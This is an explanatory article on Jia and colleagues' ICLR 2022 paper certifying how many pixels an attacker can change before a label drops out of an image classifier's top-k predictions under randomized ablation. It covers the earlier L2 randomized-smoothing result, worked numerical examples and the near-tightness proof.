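# Almost tight L0-norm certified robustness of top-k predictions: the ICLR 2022 paper by Jia, Wang, Cao, Liu and Gong

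## The problem, and the earlier L2 result for top-k predictions

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, prove how many pixels of an image an attacker can change, in any way, before a given label can drop out of the k labels that an image classifier ranks as most likely. The classifier must take a vote over many randomized copies of the image, but any ordinary neural network can supply the votes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the true label provably stays among the top three for 69.2% of the test images even if an attacker changes any five pixels to any colors.

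An adversarial perturbation is a change designed to make a classifier misclassify an input. Often a person would not see the change. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, give the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognize a stop sign with a few nearly invisible dots on it.

Any proof about such changes needs a measure of their size. The L2 size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 size is the number of features, here pixels, that change, regardless of how much each one changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate the L2 scale in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. With the full brightness range of 0 to 255 scaled to 1, an L2 perturbation of size 1 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80 or a thousand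 pixels by 8. The L0 sizes of those changes are 1, 10 and 1,000.

### Why pixels, and why the top k

Some attacks are naturally measured by the number of pixels they change. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel per image. They searched for its position and color with differential evolution, a trial-and-error method that keeps and recombines the best candidates, using only the classifier's output probabilities. Changing one pixel could move 68.36% of the test images in Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 16.04% of the ImageNet test images into at least one wrong class.

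The CIFAR-10 figure depends a good deal on the test set. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports success rates between 22.60% and 35.20% for three networks on the original version. The ImageNet network was AlexNet, now a very old design. The same review explains that the usual attack changes every pixel but keeps the total change small, whereas Su and colleagues' attack changes very few pixels and doesn't limit how much each one changes. Researchers still work on such attacks, and *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites versions aimed at digital pathology images and facial-expression recognition. Jia and colleagues (2022) add that L0 perturbations are easy to interpret and that an attacker can carry them out in the physical world.

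The other half of the problem is the top-k prediction, which is the set of the k labels that a classifier ranks as most likely. Many systems show their users several results in this way. Image-labeling services return several labels for a photograph, recommender systems suggest several items, and search engines return a page of results. To remove the true label from such a list, an attacker has to push it below k-th place. In *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, Tursynbek and colleagues (2020) point out that most attacks aim to replace the top label, and that success at this does not guarantee any change in the top k. They designed an attack for the harder goal. A label can stay in the top three more easily than it can stay first, so the 69.2% should not be compared with figures for top-1 predictions.

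### Defenses with and without a proof

An empirical defense has withstood the attacks people have tried on it. As Cohen and colleagues point out, this shows only that those specific attacks failed to find an adversarial perturbation, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defenses. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the outcome. For a given image and label, the certified radius is the largest size for which the proof holds. The certified top-k accuracy at a given size is the share of test images whose true label has a certified radius of at least that size.

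Cao and Gong's own defense is one example, and the certified method grew out of it. They noticed that adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes. They took adversarial versions of a handwritten 0 and drew 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each. For most of these versions, the network labeled most of the points 0. Their defense therefore samples points uniformly from a hypercube around the input, has the network label each one, and returns the most frequent label. They made the hypercube as large as they could without losing accuracy on clean validation images.

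In Cao and Gong's tests, a targeted attack by Carlini and Wagner, then the state of the art, succeeded every time against an ordinary network. Against the vote, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and less than 7% of the time on CIFAR-10. They also tested an attacker who knew about the vote and pushed each adversarial example further in the same direction. This raised the success rate on MNIST to as much as 64% when the attacker doubled the noise. They did not prove that the vote would withstand other attacks. A later attack by He and colleagues, called OptMargin, imitates the vote with a small number of perturbed points and looks for an input for which the network misclassifies those points too. According to *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), OptMargin evaded the defense.

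Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy to prove a first robustness guarantee for a version of the vote with Gaussian noise, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact radius and called the method randomized smoothing.

Cao and Gong returned to the idea with Jinyuan Jia and Binghui Wang in a paper on top-k predictions under L2 perturbations, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020 with Cao as second author. The L0 paper was posted online in November 2020 and appeared at ICLR 2022. It added Hongbin Liu as an author and listed Cao third of five, but does not state who contributed what. Both papers credit Cao and Gong's 2017 work with proposing smoothing with uniform noise as a defense, though without a proof. This is partly self-citation, but Cohen and colleagues, whose paper shares no author with these, also list the 2017 method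 as a similar technique without guarantees.

### How the vote works, and why it moves slowly

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from any base classifier, which it treats as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, records the label that the base classifier outputs, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The recorded counts estimate each label probability, the chance that the base classifier outputs that label for a noisy copy of the image. The smoothed classifier returns the most probable label, or the k most probable labels.

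If an attacker adds a small perturbation to the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. When the noise is wide compared with the shift, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most noisy copies of the altered image could just as well have come from the original. The base classifier gives the same output for a given copy either way, so the vote can change only through the part of the clouds that does not overlap.

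Cohen and colleagues turn this into a number by looking for the worst case. Among all base classifiers that give a label the probability p on the original image, which one loses the most when the image shifts? By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, it is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the shift, with the label on the side that the image is leaving. For that classifier the label probability falls from p to

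Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where s is the L2 size of the shift, Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, a label that holds 90% of the vote cannot drop below about 61% under a shift of size 0.5. No base classifier can do worse than this, whatever its architecture. A rival label gains by the mirror-image formula, from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + s/σ). The top label is safe until the two meet, and solving for that point gives Cohen and colleagues' certified radius for top-1 predictions:

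R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here p can be a lower bound on the top label's probability and q an upper bound on every other label's.

The base classifier must recognize images under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. They still found a trade-off between accuracy and the size of the perturbations they could certify against. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of ImageNet test images without an attack, and they certified 49% at L2 size 0.5. To certify any images at size 3, they needed σ = 1, which reduced accuracy without an attack to 44% and left 12% certified at that size. Certification is also slow. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, because they used 100,000 noisy copies of each to keep the chance of stating a wrong radius at or below 0.1%.

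### From the top label to the top k

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended this to the whole list. Fix a label l, usually the true one. Let p be a lower bound on its label probability. Take upper bounds on the label probabilities of all the other labels, keep the k largest of these bounds, and write them in increasing order as q₁, q₂, …, qₖ. Let Qₜ be the sum of the first t of them, so that Q₁ is the bound for the weakest of the k rivals and Qₖ is the total for all k. Then l stays in the top k for every perturbation with an L2 size below R, where R is the unique solution of

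Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of [ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Qₜ) + R/σ) / t ].

The left side is the lowest probability l can have after a shift of size R, as in the top-1 case. The right side is new. An attacker needs k other labels to overtake l to push it out of the top k, so the right side bounds the weakest of those k. Bounding that label alone would overestimate what the attacker can do when several rivals are about equally strong, because it would let them all gain from the same noisy copies, even though each copy votes for only one label.

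Jia and colleagues therefore bound rivals in groups. The formula for a single rival also applies to a group treated as one big label. If t rivals have a total probability of at most Qₜ before the attack, their total after it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(Qₜ) + R/σ). The weakest of the k rivals cannot exceed the average of any group drawn from them, because it cannot exceed that group's weakest member. So dividing the group's total bound by t gives a ceiling on the weakest rival, and the minimum over t is the lowest such ceiling. Each group contains the t rivals with the smallest bounds, which makes its ceiling as low as possible. The k rivals themselves must be the labels with the largest bounds, because the proof must hold for whichever k labels the attacker promotes.

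In a made-up example with σ = 0.5 and k = 3, l has 40% of the vote and three rivals have 20% each. With t = 1, the certified radius is 0.147. At that radius, l could fall to 29.2% and any one rival could rise to 29.2%, but all three rivals could not do so together, because the four labels would then have about 117% of the vote. With t = 3, the radius is 0.211, the point at which all four labels would have 25% each. The joint bound therefore gives a certified radius more than 40% larger using the same information about the classifier.

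A larger group does not always give a larger radius. If the three rivals have 30%, 15% and 5%, the best choice is t = 1, which gives a radius of about 0.35, compared with 0.24 for t = 3. The attacker's difficulty in this case is raising the last rival from 5%, and averaging that rival with the stronger ones understates the difficulty.

For k = 1, the minimum has a single term and the equation becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₁) + R/σ). Since Φ is strictly increasing, the arguments are equal, so R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q₁)), which is Cohen and colleagues' radius. Like their radius, the top-k radius is tight under mild conditions on the bounds.

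For larger k there is no such closed formula. Jia and colleagues solve the equation for each t by binary search and keep the largest of the k solutions. Binary search works because the left side of the equation falls and the right side rises as R grows. The search stops slightly below the true value, so it doesn't overstate the certified radius.

The authors compare two methods for computing the bounds p and q₁, …, qₖ from the counted votes. The simpler method, BinoCP, computes a lower confidence bound p for l and gives every rival the upper bound 1 − p. SimuEM computes a separate bound for each label, each strict enough that all of them hold together with the desired confidence. Both methods cap Qₜ at 1 − p, since the rivals' probabilities can add up to at most 1 minus the probability of l. SimuEM did better at small radii, while BinoCP did better at large ones, where p is close to 1 and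 1 − p is a good enough bound for the rivals.

For the experiments, they reused Cohen and colleagues' trained networks, with σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. For perturbations of L2 size 0.5, the certified accuracies were as follows.

| Dataset | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

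The top-1 figure for ImageNet, 46.6%, is a little below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues report at the same perturbation size. The two radius formulas are the same at k = 1, but Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for that size, 0.25, and the 46.6% is for σ = 0.5. The benefit of a larger k differs between the datasets. On ImageNet, the gap between top-1 and top-5 stays about as wide under attack as without one, while on CIFAR-10 the gaps between the different k narrow as the perturbation grows.

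The theorem holds for any base classifier, so these percentages depend on the networks available in 2019 as much as on the mathematics. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to clean up the noisy copies, then labels them with a much stronger classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

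Even with a better network, an L2 radius of 0.5 is only about half the brightness range of a single color value, so an attacker who can change even one pixel freely can exceed it. For such attacks, Jia and colleagues (2022) kept the vote but replaced the Gaussian noise with randomized ablation, which leaves a random selection of pixels visible and blanks the rest.

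## How the pixel certificate is derived and computed

The pixel certificate builds on randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. For an image with d pixels, randomized ablation keeps e pixels chosen at random and blanks the rest. The base classifier labels the resulting copy, and the vote over many copies works as it does with Gaussian noise. Jia and colleagues (2022) keep 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image (about 5%) and 1,000 of the 50,176 in an ImageNet image (about 2%).

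### The blank symbol

A blank pixel must be encoded differently from a black one, because black is information about the image. Levine and Feizi therefore describe each pixel with six numbers instead of three, adding 1 minus each of the red, green and blue values. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and a blank is six zeros, which no color can produce. They also tried filling the blanks with the average color of the training images. This lowered the median certified radius only slightly on MNIST, from 8 pixels to 7, and left it at 7 on CIFAR-10.

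Lee and colleagues, working at the same time, replaced the dropped values with random ones, so their base classifier has no direct way to tell which values are original. Levine and Feizi estimated how much information about the original each method keeps for an ImageNet-sized input, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. When both methods are set to need the same share of the vote to certify one changed value, an ablated copy keeps about 116,000 bits and a randomized copy about 51,000.

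The base classifier has to be trained on ablated images, with the same e that is used for prediction. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, a network given only 50 pixels at a time labeled 68% of the test images correctly, and the vote was correct on 74%.

### How far an attack can move one label

Suppose an attacker changes r pixels to any colors. A pixel counts once, however many of its color channels change. If a random selection misses all r changed pixels, the ablated copy is identical before and after the attack, because the changed pixels are blank in both cases. The base classifier then gives the same label, so the attack can affect only votes whose selection includes at least one changed pixel.

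There are C(d, e) ways to choose e pixels out of d, and C(d−r, e) of them avoid the changed ones. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d−r, e)/C(d, e).

If a toy image has five pixels and each copy keeps two of them, there are ten possible selections. Four of these include any given pixel, so Δ = 0.4 when the attacker changes one pixel. For CIFAR-10 with e = 50, Δ is 4.9% for one changed pixel and 22.2% for five. For ImageNet with e = 1,000, it is 9.6% for five. The positions of the changed pixels don't matter, because every selection is equally likely.

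At worst, every affected copy voted for a label before the attack and none does afterwards. So no label probability can fall by more than Δ, and by the same reasoning none can rise by more than Δ. Levine and Feizi derive two conditions from this for the top label, where p is a lower bound on its label probability and q is an upper bound on every other label's:

- p − Δ > 0.5, so that the label keeps a majority, or
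- p − Δ > q + Δ, so that it stays ahead of the runner-up.

If the label probabilities were known exactly, the runner-up condition would certify at least as much as the majority condition, because q cannot exceed 1 − p. In practice, the runner-up condition needs a separate bound for every label, and all of these bounds must hold at once. Levine and Feizi used the majority condition in their experiments and took the sampling procedure from Cohen and colleagues.

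With a larger e, the base classifier receives more of the image, but Δ grows faster with r. On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, accuracy was 32% with 5 pixels kept, 97% with 45 and 99% with 100. The median certified radius peaked at 8 pixels with 40 or 45 kept and fell to 4 with 100.

### From one rival to k rivals

For top-k predictions, Jia and colleagues (2022) divide all possible ablated copies into three sets. Set A contains the copies that can come only from the original image, because they show at least one changed pixel in its old color. Set B contains those that can come only from the attacked image. Set C contains those that can come from either, because they show none of the changed pixels. In the toy image, A and B have four copies each and C has six. Before the attack, a random copy falls in A with probability Δ and in B with probability 0. The attack swaps these two probabilities.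 Each copy in C has the same probability before and after the attack.

Suppose a label l has at least a share p of the vote on the original image. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Cohen and colleagues also used, the worst base classifier for l is one that gives l its votes on the copies that the attack makes least likely. This classifier assigns l to every copy in A, then to enough of C to reach p. The attack removes A, which leaves l with p − Δ.

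In the worst case for a group of rivals, all its votes on the original image lie in C, where the attack cannot remove them, and it also receives every copy in B. This is consistent with the rivals' original vote shares because the original image never produces the copies in B. A group with a total of at most Q before the attack can therefore reach Q + Δ after it.

The rest follows the earlier L2 theorem. With Qₜ again standing for the sum of the t smallest of the k largest rival bounds, l stays in the top k if

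p − Δ > min over t = 1, …, k of [ (Qₜ + Δ) / t ].

The certified radius is the largest r for which this condition holds. Checking it requires only addition and subtraction, with no normal distribution, because a copy's probability either stays the same, drops to zero or rises from zero.

For k = 1, the condition reduces to Levine and Feizi's comparison with the runner-up, apart from a rounding step described below. Jia and colleagues present the Neyman–Pearson lemma as a technical advance over Levine and Feizi's simpler argument. The lemma is not strictly necessary for the certificate, since the simpler argument also gives Qₜ + Δ if the group is treated as a single label. But the lemma also identifies the worst-case classifier, which matters for whether anyone could prove a larger radius.

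### Why the rivals must share the gain

As under Gaussian noise, a copy that helps one rival cannot help another, so the k rivals together gain at most Δ. Using only t = 1 in the condition above would in effect let each rival gain Δ, for a total of kΔ, which would often make the radius smaller than necessary.

The same problem arises with patch attacks, in which the attacker can change everything within one small region. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, give an example with 17 votes: 9 for panda, 4 for cat and 4 for dog. A patch controls three of the panda votes, so panda can fall to 6 and either cat or dog can rise to 7. Checking the rivals one at a time certifies panda only for the top three, because each rival could overtake it. But cat and dog can have at most 11 votes between them, an average of 5.5,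 so they cannot both reach 6 and panda is certain to stay in the top two.

With many labels, this can make a certificate useless. When Zhou and colleagues applied an existing one-at-a-time method to ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, the smallest k it could certify averaged 199 out of 1,000 labels. Their method instead calculates the minimum number of extra votes needed to bring enough rivals level with the true label, then checks whether the attacker controls that many.

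### A simple rule

A weaker but simpler condition needs only p. All the rivals together have at most 1 − p of the vote, so Qₖ can be replaced by 1 − p. With t = k, the condition becomes

p − Δ > (1 − p + Δ)/k,

which rearranges to

p − Δ > 1/(k+1).

If l has more than a quarter of the vote after the attack, three other labels cannot each have as much as l, because the four shares would add up to more than 1. For k = 1, the rule is Levine and Feizi's majority condition.

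Under the rule, a larger k lowers the share of the vote a label needs. On ImageNet, a label needs about 59.6% of the vote to be guaranteed first place after five pixels are changed, but only 34.6% to be guaranteed a place in the top three. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 72.2% and 47.2%.

The certified radius under ablation has a ceiling, because a label's probability can fall by up to Δ however large its lead. With 50 of 1,024 pixels kept, even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 13 pixels for top-1 and 27 for top-3. Under Gaussian noise, the L2 radius instead grows without limit as p approaches 1.

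### A worked example

In a hypothetical CIFAR-10 example with d = 1,024 and e = 50, the lower bound for l is 0.50 and the three largest upper bounds among its rivals are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. For top-1, l must remain more probable than the rival at 0.20. For top-3, the sums are Q₁ = 0.10, Q₂ = 0.25 and Q₃ = 0.45, and t = 3 gives the lowest ceiling in both rows shown.

| Prediction | Changed pixels | Δ | l keeps at least | Ceiling on the weakest of the k rivals | Certified |
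|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 3 | 0.1396 | 0.3604 | 0.3396 | Yes |
| Top-1 | 4 | 0.1817 | 0.3183 | 0.3817 | No |
| Top-3 | 6 | 0.2600 | 0.2400 | 0.2367 | Yes |
| Top-3 | 7 | 0.2964 | 0.2036 | 0.2488 | No |

The certified radius is therefore 3 pixels for top-1 and 6 for top-3. At 6 pixels, the three rivals could together have 0.45 + 0.26 = 0.71 of the vote. Even if the attacker divided the gain to make their shares equal, each would have 0.2367, slightly less than l.

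The weaker conditions give smaller radii here. Checking each rival separately (t = 1) certifies only 4 pixels for top-3, because it gives the whole gain to the rival at 0.10, as if the other two were already strong enough to beat l. The simple rule certifies 5 pixels rather than 6, because it assumes that the three rivals hold all of the remaining 0.50, when they hold at most 0.45. For top-1, the majority condition certifies nothing, since l does not have more than half of the vote even without an attack.

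### From counted votes to a radius

An image has too many possible ablated copies to run the base classifier on all of them, about 3 × 10⁸⁵ for CIFAR-10 with e = 50. Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore draw n = 100,000 copies at random, count how often the classifier predicts each label, and compute bounds on the label probabilities with SimuEM, the method from their L2 paper.

SimuEM uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a probability from a count. If l received n_l votes, its lower bound is the probability at which a result of n_l votes or more would have only a small chance, α/c. Here α is the error that the whole procedure may make, 0.001, and c is the number of classes. The upper bound for a rival j works the same way in the other direction. In terms of the beta distribution, with B(x; a, b) for its x-quantile, the bounds are

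p = B(α/c; n_l, n − n_l + 1) and qⱼ = B(1 − α/c; nⱼ + 1, n − nⱼ).

Each of the c bounds fails with probability at most α/c, so the chance that any of them fails is at most α. This is the Bonferroni correction, which holds even though the counts depend on each other. Jia and colleagues (2019) considered two textbook methods for bounding several probabilities at once. One needs an expected count of at least five for every label, but many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels do not reach that. The other method's confidence level is only approximate.

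In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) show with a counterexample that dividing α by 2 for top-1 predictions is wrong, even though the formula uses only two labels. They agree that α/c is conservative when there are many classes. They instead use a preliminary sample to merge the unlikely classes into one group, then divide α by the much smaller number of groups.

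With 100,000 copies, this gains little for a label in the middle of the range. A label with exactly half of the votes gets a lower bound of 49.4% with 10 classes and 49.2% with 1,000. The number of copies matters more. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 classes, the bound would be 47.6%.

Jia and colleagues (2022) then round the lower bound p up to the next multiple of 1/C(d, e) and round the rivals' bounds down. They can do this because the base classifier always gives the same label for the same copy, so each label's exact probability is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, e). In the five-pixel toy image, with its ten copies, rounding would raise a lower bound of 0.43 to 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes a bound by less than 10⁻⁸⁵. Because of the rounding, their top-1 radius is never smaller than the one from Levine and Feizi's runner-up condition, but they found only negligible differences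 in certified accuracy.

As in the L2 method, Jia et al. cap each Qₜ at 1 − p and use a binary search. Here the search finds the largest whole number r that satisfies the condition.

Labeling the copies is again the slow part, and many of the 100,000 may be unnecessary. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that ten copies are sometimes enough to show that an image cannot be certified at a given size. He proposes bounds that stay valid after every new copy, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. He also shows that Clopper–Pearson bounds are slightly too cautious and gives a tighter version. The improvement is largest when p is close to 1. This matters more for Gaussian noise, where the radius rises steeply near 1, than for ablation, where the radius has a maximum.

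### What the 99.9% confidence covers

The 99.9% confidence means that, for one image, all the bounds hold in at least 99.9% of random draws of ablated copies. When they hold, the theorem covers every change to at most r pixels, even by an attacker who knows the classifier in full. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that an unlucky sample makes the stated radius too large, not the success rate of attacks.

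Some certificates in a test set may be wrong, and with 500 images the expected number is at most 0.5. Jia and colleagues (2019) give a formula, taken from Cohen and colleagues, that corrects the certified accuracy for these possible errors. For the 69.2% top-3 result on 500 ImageNet images, the formula gives a certified accuracy of at least 68.2%, again with 99.9% confidence. This bound applies only to those 500 images and does not include the uncertainty about other photographs.

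The certificate also describes an ideal smoothed classifier, which ranks labels by their exact probabilities. A real system estimates the ranking from a limited number of copies and may put two labels with similar probabilities in the wrong order. Levine and Feizi handle this with a separate sampling procedure that has its own error rate and abstains when the leading labels are too close. The top-k version in Jia and colleagues (2019) compares each of the k leading labels with the next one down and abstains if any pair is too close to separate.

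## What "almost tight" means

A certificate can be correct and still understate how robust a classifier is, because a better proof might certify more pixels from the same votes. Jia and colleagues (2022) prove a second theorem that limits this possible improvement. If r_l is the certified radius of a label l, then without knowing more about the base classifier, nobody can certify more than r_l pixels for top-1 predictions, or more than r_l + 1 for larger k. The radius is therefore tight for top-1 and at most one pixel short for larger k, which explains the "almost" in the paper's title.

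Theorem 2 shows that for any perturbation that changes more pixels than this limit, some base classifier fits all the known bounds on the label probabilities but still fails on the altered image. It fails if l drops out of the top k or if there is a tie, because the certificate requires l to be strictly ahead.

The theorem has three conditions. As before, e is the number of pixels kept, p is the lower bound for label l, and Qₖ is the sum of the k largest upper bounds among the other labels.

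- The image has at least r_l + e + 1 pixels. With 1,024 pixels and 50 kept, this holds for every radius up to 973, far more than the method can certify.
- p + Qₖ is at most 1. Otherwise no classifier could give l its lower bound and all k rivals their upper bounds at the same time.
- p plus the upper bounds of all the other labels is at least 1. Otherwise l must have more than p, and p is needlessly low.

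### A classifier built to fail

The proof constructs the failing classifier. For the hypothetical CIFAR-10 picture from the previous section, the top-3 certificate stops at 6 pixels. If the attacker changes 7, Δ is 0.2964.

As in the derivation of the certificate, the classifier assigns label l first to the copies that the attack will remove. It divides the copies that only the attacked image can produce among the three rivals so that all three end up with equal vote totals.

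| Label | Only from the original | From either image | Only from the attacked image | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0.2964 | 0.2036 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2036 |
| Rival 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0488 | 0.20 | 0.2488 |
| Rival 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0988 | 0.15 | 0.2488 |
| Rival 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1488 | 0.10 | 0.2488 |
| All others | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the original image, this classifier matches every bound in that example. On the altered image, l ranks fourth. The rivals all reach 0.2488, the upper bound that the certificate computes for the weakest of them. If a rival were already above the common level, the classifier would give it no new copies and divide them among the others.

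The construction is simpler for top-1 because a single rival label receives all the new copies. The certificate stops exactly where that label can catch up with l. If Δ is larger than p, the classifier assigns l only to copies that the attack removes, so l ends with no votes.

In the example, l can lose outright when 7 pixels are perturbed, so no proof that relies only on these bounds can certify 7. Theorem 2 rules out only 8 or more. The example does not settle whether the seventh pixel, which the theorem leaves open, could be certified in other cases.

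### Why the L2 result is exact

The earlier theorem for L2 perturbations has no such gap. Jia and colleagues (2019) prove that for every perturbation larger than the certified radius R, some classifier fits the bounds and drops l out of the top k, without counting ties. Their construction also gives each rival a region of the space of noisy copies, but the regions are harder to find.

With Gaussian noise, the attack makes some copies much more likely and others much less likely, depending on how far they lie in the direction of the shift. Each region must therefore have a probability equal to the rival's upper bound before the attack and an equal share of the rival group's total probability after it.

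To find such a region, they use a slab between two parallel planes at right angles to the shift. They slide it along the shift, adjusting its width to keep its probability before the attack the same. Its probability after the attack changes continuously from at least the target at one end of the slide to at most the target at the other, so by the Intermediate Value Theorem it equals the target somewhere. They remove that slab from the space and, by induction, repeat the search for the next rival in what is left. They give any stronger rivals outside the group regions with at least the same probability after the attack.

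At R, l is tied with the competing labels. Beyond R, l's share keeps falling and the bound for those labels keeps rising, so even a slightly larger perturbation puts l below them.

With randomized ablation, every copy that an image can produce is equally likely, so the probability of a region depends only on how many copies it contains. The proof therefore needs no slabs or induction. But a region must contain a whole number of copies. If an equal division would give a rival 1.5 copies, no region has the required probability, and the Intermediate Value Theorem does not apply because the number of copies jumps from 1 to 2.

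Jia and colleagues (2022) deal with this by rounding. They give each rival in the group a region that may fall short of its target by up to one copy, so they must show that l loses even to this reduced level. At r_l + 1 changed pixels, they know only that l is no higher than the full level. They therefore let the attacker change one more pixel. The condition on image size guarantees that this pixel affects at least one more copy, so l drops by at least one copy and the rivals gain at least one, which makes up for the rounding.

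The rounding is tiny compared with the effect of changing one more pixel. In the CIFAR-10 example, going from 7 to 8 changed pixels affects about 10⁸⁴ more copies, while the proof requires only one.

### Counting the votes

The paper attributes the gap to the discrete space of copies. The following count, which is not in the paper, suggests that the gap comes from how the proof rounds and that the certificate is already as large as possible.

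Let N = C(d, e) be the number of possible copies. Let L be the lower bound on the number of votes for l, and Pⱼ the upper bound on the number for rival j. Let m = NΔ be the number of copies that show a changed pixel, which is also the number of votes the attacker can change. L and Pⱼ are whole numbers because the certificate first rounds the probability bounds to whole numbers of copies.

After the attack, l may have only L − m votes. A rival with Pⱼ votes then needs max(0, L − m − Pⱼ) more to draw level, and the attacker has m new votes to hand out. So l is safe exactly when the k rivals together need more than that:

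Σ max(0, L − m − Pⱼ) > m, summed over the k rivals.

This is the condition of Theorem 1 in another form. When its condition is multiplied out, the theorem certifies l if, for some t, the combined votes of the t weakest rivals fall short of t(L − m) by more than m. The best choice of t includes only the rivals with fewer than L − m votes, and all of them, which gives the sum above.

At r_l + 1 pixels the condition fails, so the rivals need at most m votes in total. Each needs a whole number of votes, which the attacker can supply without rounding, so all k rivals can at least tie with l. If m exceeds L, l can end with no votes, and no rival can be behind it. Since Theorem 2 counts ties as failures, no proof can certify more than r_l pixels for any k, just as for top-1.

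The published proof misses this because it compares l with a rival's target minus one full copy. But l's remaining vote count is a whole number, so if it is no larger than the target, it is also no larger than the target rounded down.

An example with a four-pixel image shows the difference. Each copy keeps one pixel, so there are four copies, and each changed pixel affects one of them. Label l has three votes, one rival has one, and two other labels have none. For top-2, the count is as follows.

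| Changed pixels | Votes open to the attacker | l keeps | Votes the two rivals need | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Certified |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | A tie is possible |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | l can lose outright |

The certified radius is 1, and all three conditions of Theorem 2 hold. With two changed pixels, an equal division would give each rival 1.5 votes. The published proof subtracts a full vote, leaving 0.5, which is less than the one vote that l keeps, so the proof doesn't apply until a third pixel is changed. Rounding 1.5 down to 1 instead is enough to produce the tie with two.

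The extra pixel can turn a tie into a loss. With two changed pixels in this example, both rivals would need two votes each to beat l. That is three more in total than they have, and the attacker can add only two. A system that always settled ties in favor of l could therefore safely certify two pixels. But then the top-1 radius would not always be tight either, since its proof also relies on ties. For real images the distinction hardly matters, because an exact tie among about 10⁸⁵ copies is very unlikely.

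Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of comparison against patch attacks, and they call the number of votes the rivals need the "smallest tie cost".

### When the bounds are estimates

Both theorems take the probability bounds as given. More samples can narrow the estimated bounds and so increase the certified radius without contradicting the tightness result. Tightness also does not reduce the small risk that a misleading sample made one of the bounds wrong.

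Estimated bounds can also break the condition that p + Qₖ is at most 1. Suppose l gets 40% of the votes on 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, and three rivals get 20% each. To allow for error, l's lower bound is slightly below 40% and each rival's upper bound is slightly above 20%, so together the bounds exceed 100% by almost one percentage point. Even a unanimous vote for l breaks the condition when k is larger than 1. The lower bound for l is then slightly below 1, and each rival's upper bound equals the difference even though it got no votes, so the bounds of two or more rivals bring the total above 1.

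In such cases Theorem 2, as stated, does not apply, but the certificate remains valid because Jia and colleagues cap the rivals' total at 1 − p. Counting votes suggests that the capped certificate is also as large as possible. The k rivals can start with at most N − L votes in total, and they need k(L − m) to tie. If N − L + m is at least k(L − m), and the rivals' separate bounds also allow it, the attacker can arrange a tie. The capped certificate checks these same two limits.

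### What a larger radius would require

A certificate is tight only relative to the information it uses. If we know p but nothing about the individual rivals, the simple rule from the previous section is the best possible, and it certifies 5 pixels in the CIFAR-10 example. With information about the rivals, the best possible answer for the same classifier is 6.

A real network may well withstand more than r_l changed pixels. The worst-case classifier in the table above assigns the label l to every copy that shows any of the seven pixels the attacker will change, but to only about 29% of the copies that show none of them. The theorem allows a classifier built around one attack, but there is no reason to expect a network trained on ordinary images to behave this way. A proof that used this fact would require some knowledge of where the network's votes come from. Jia and colleagues name this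 as future work.

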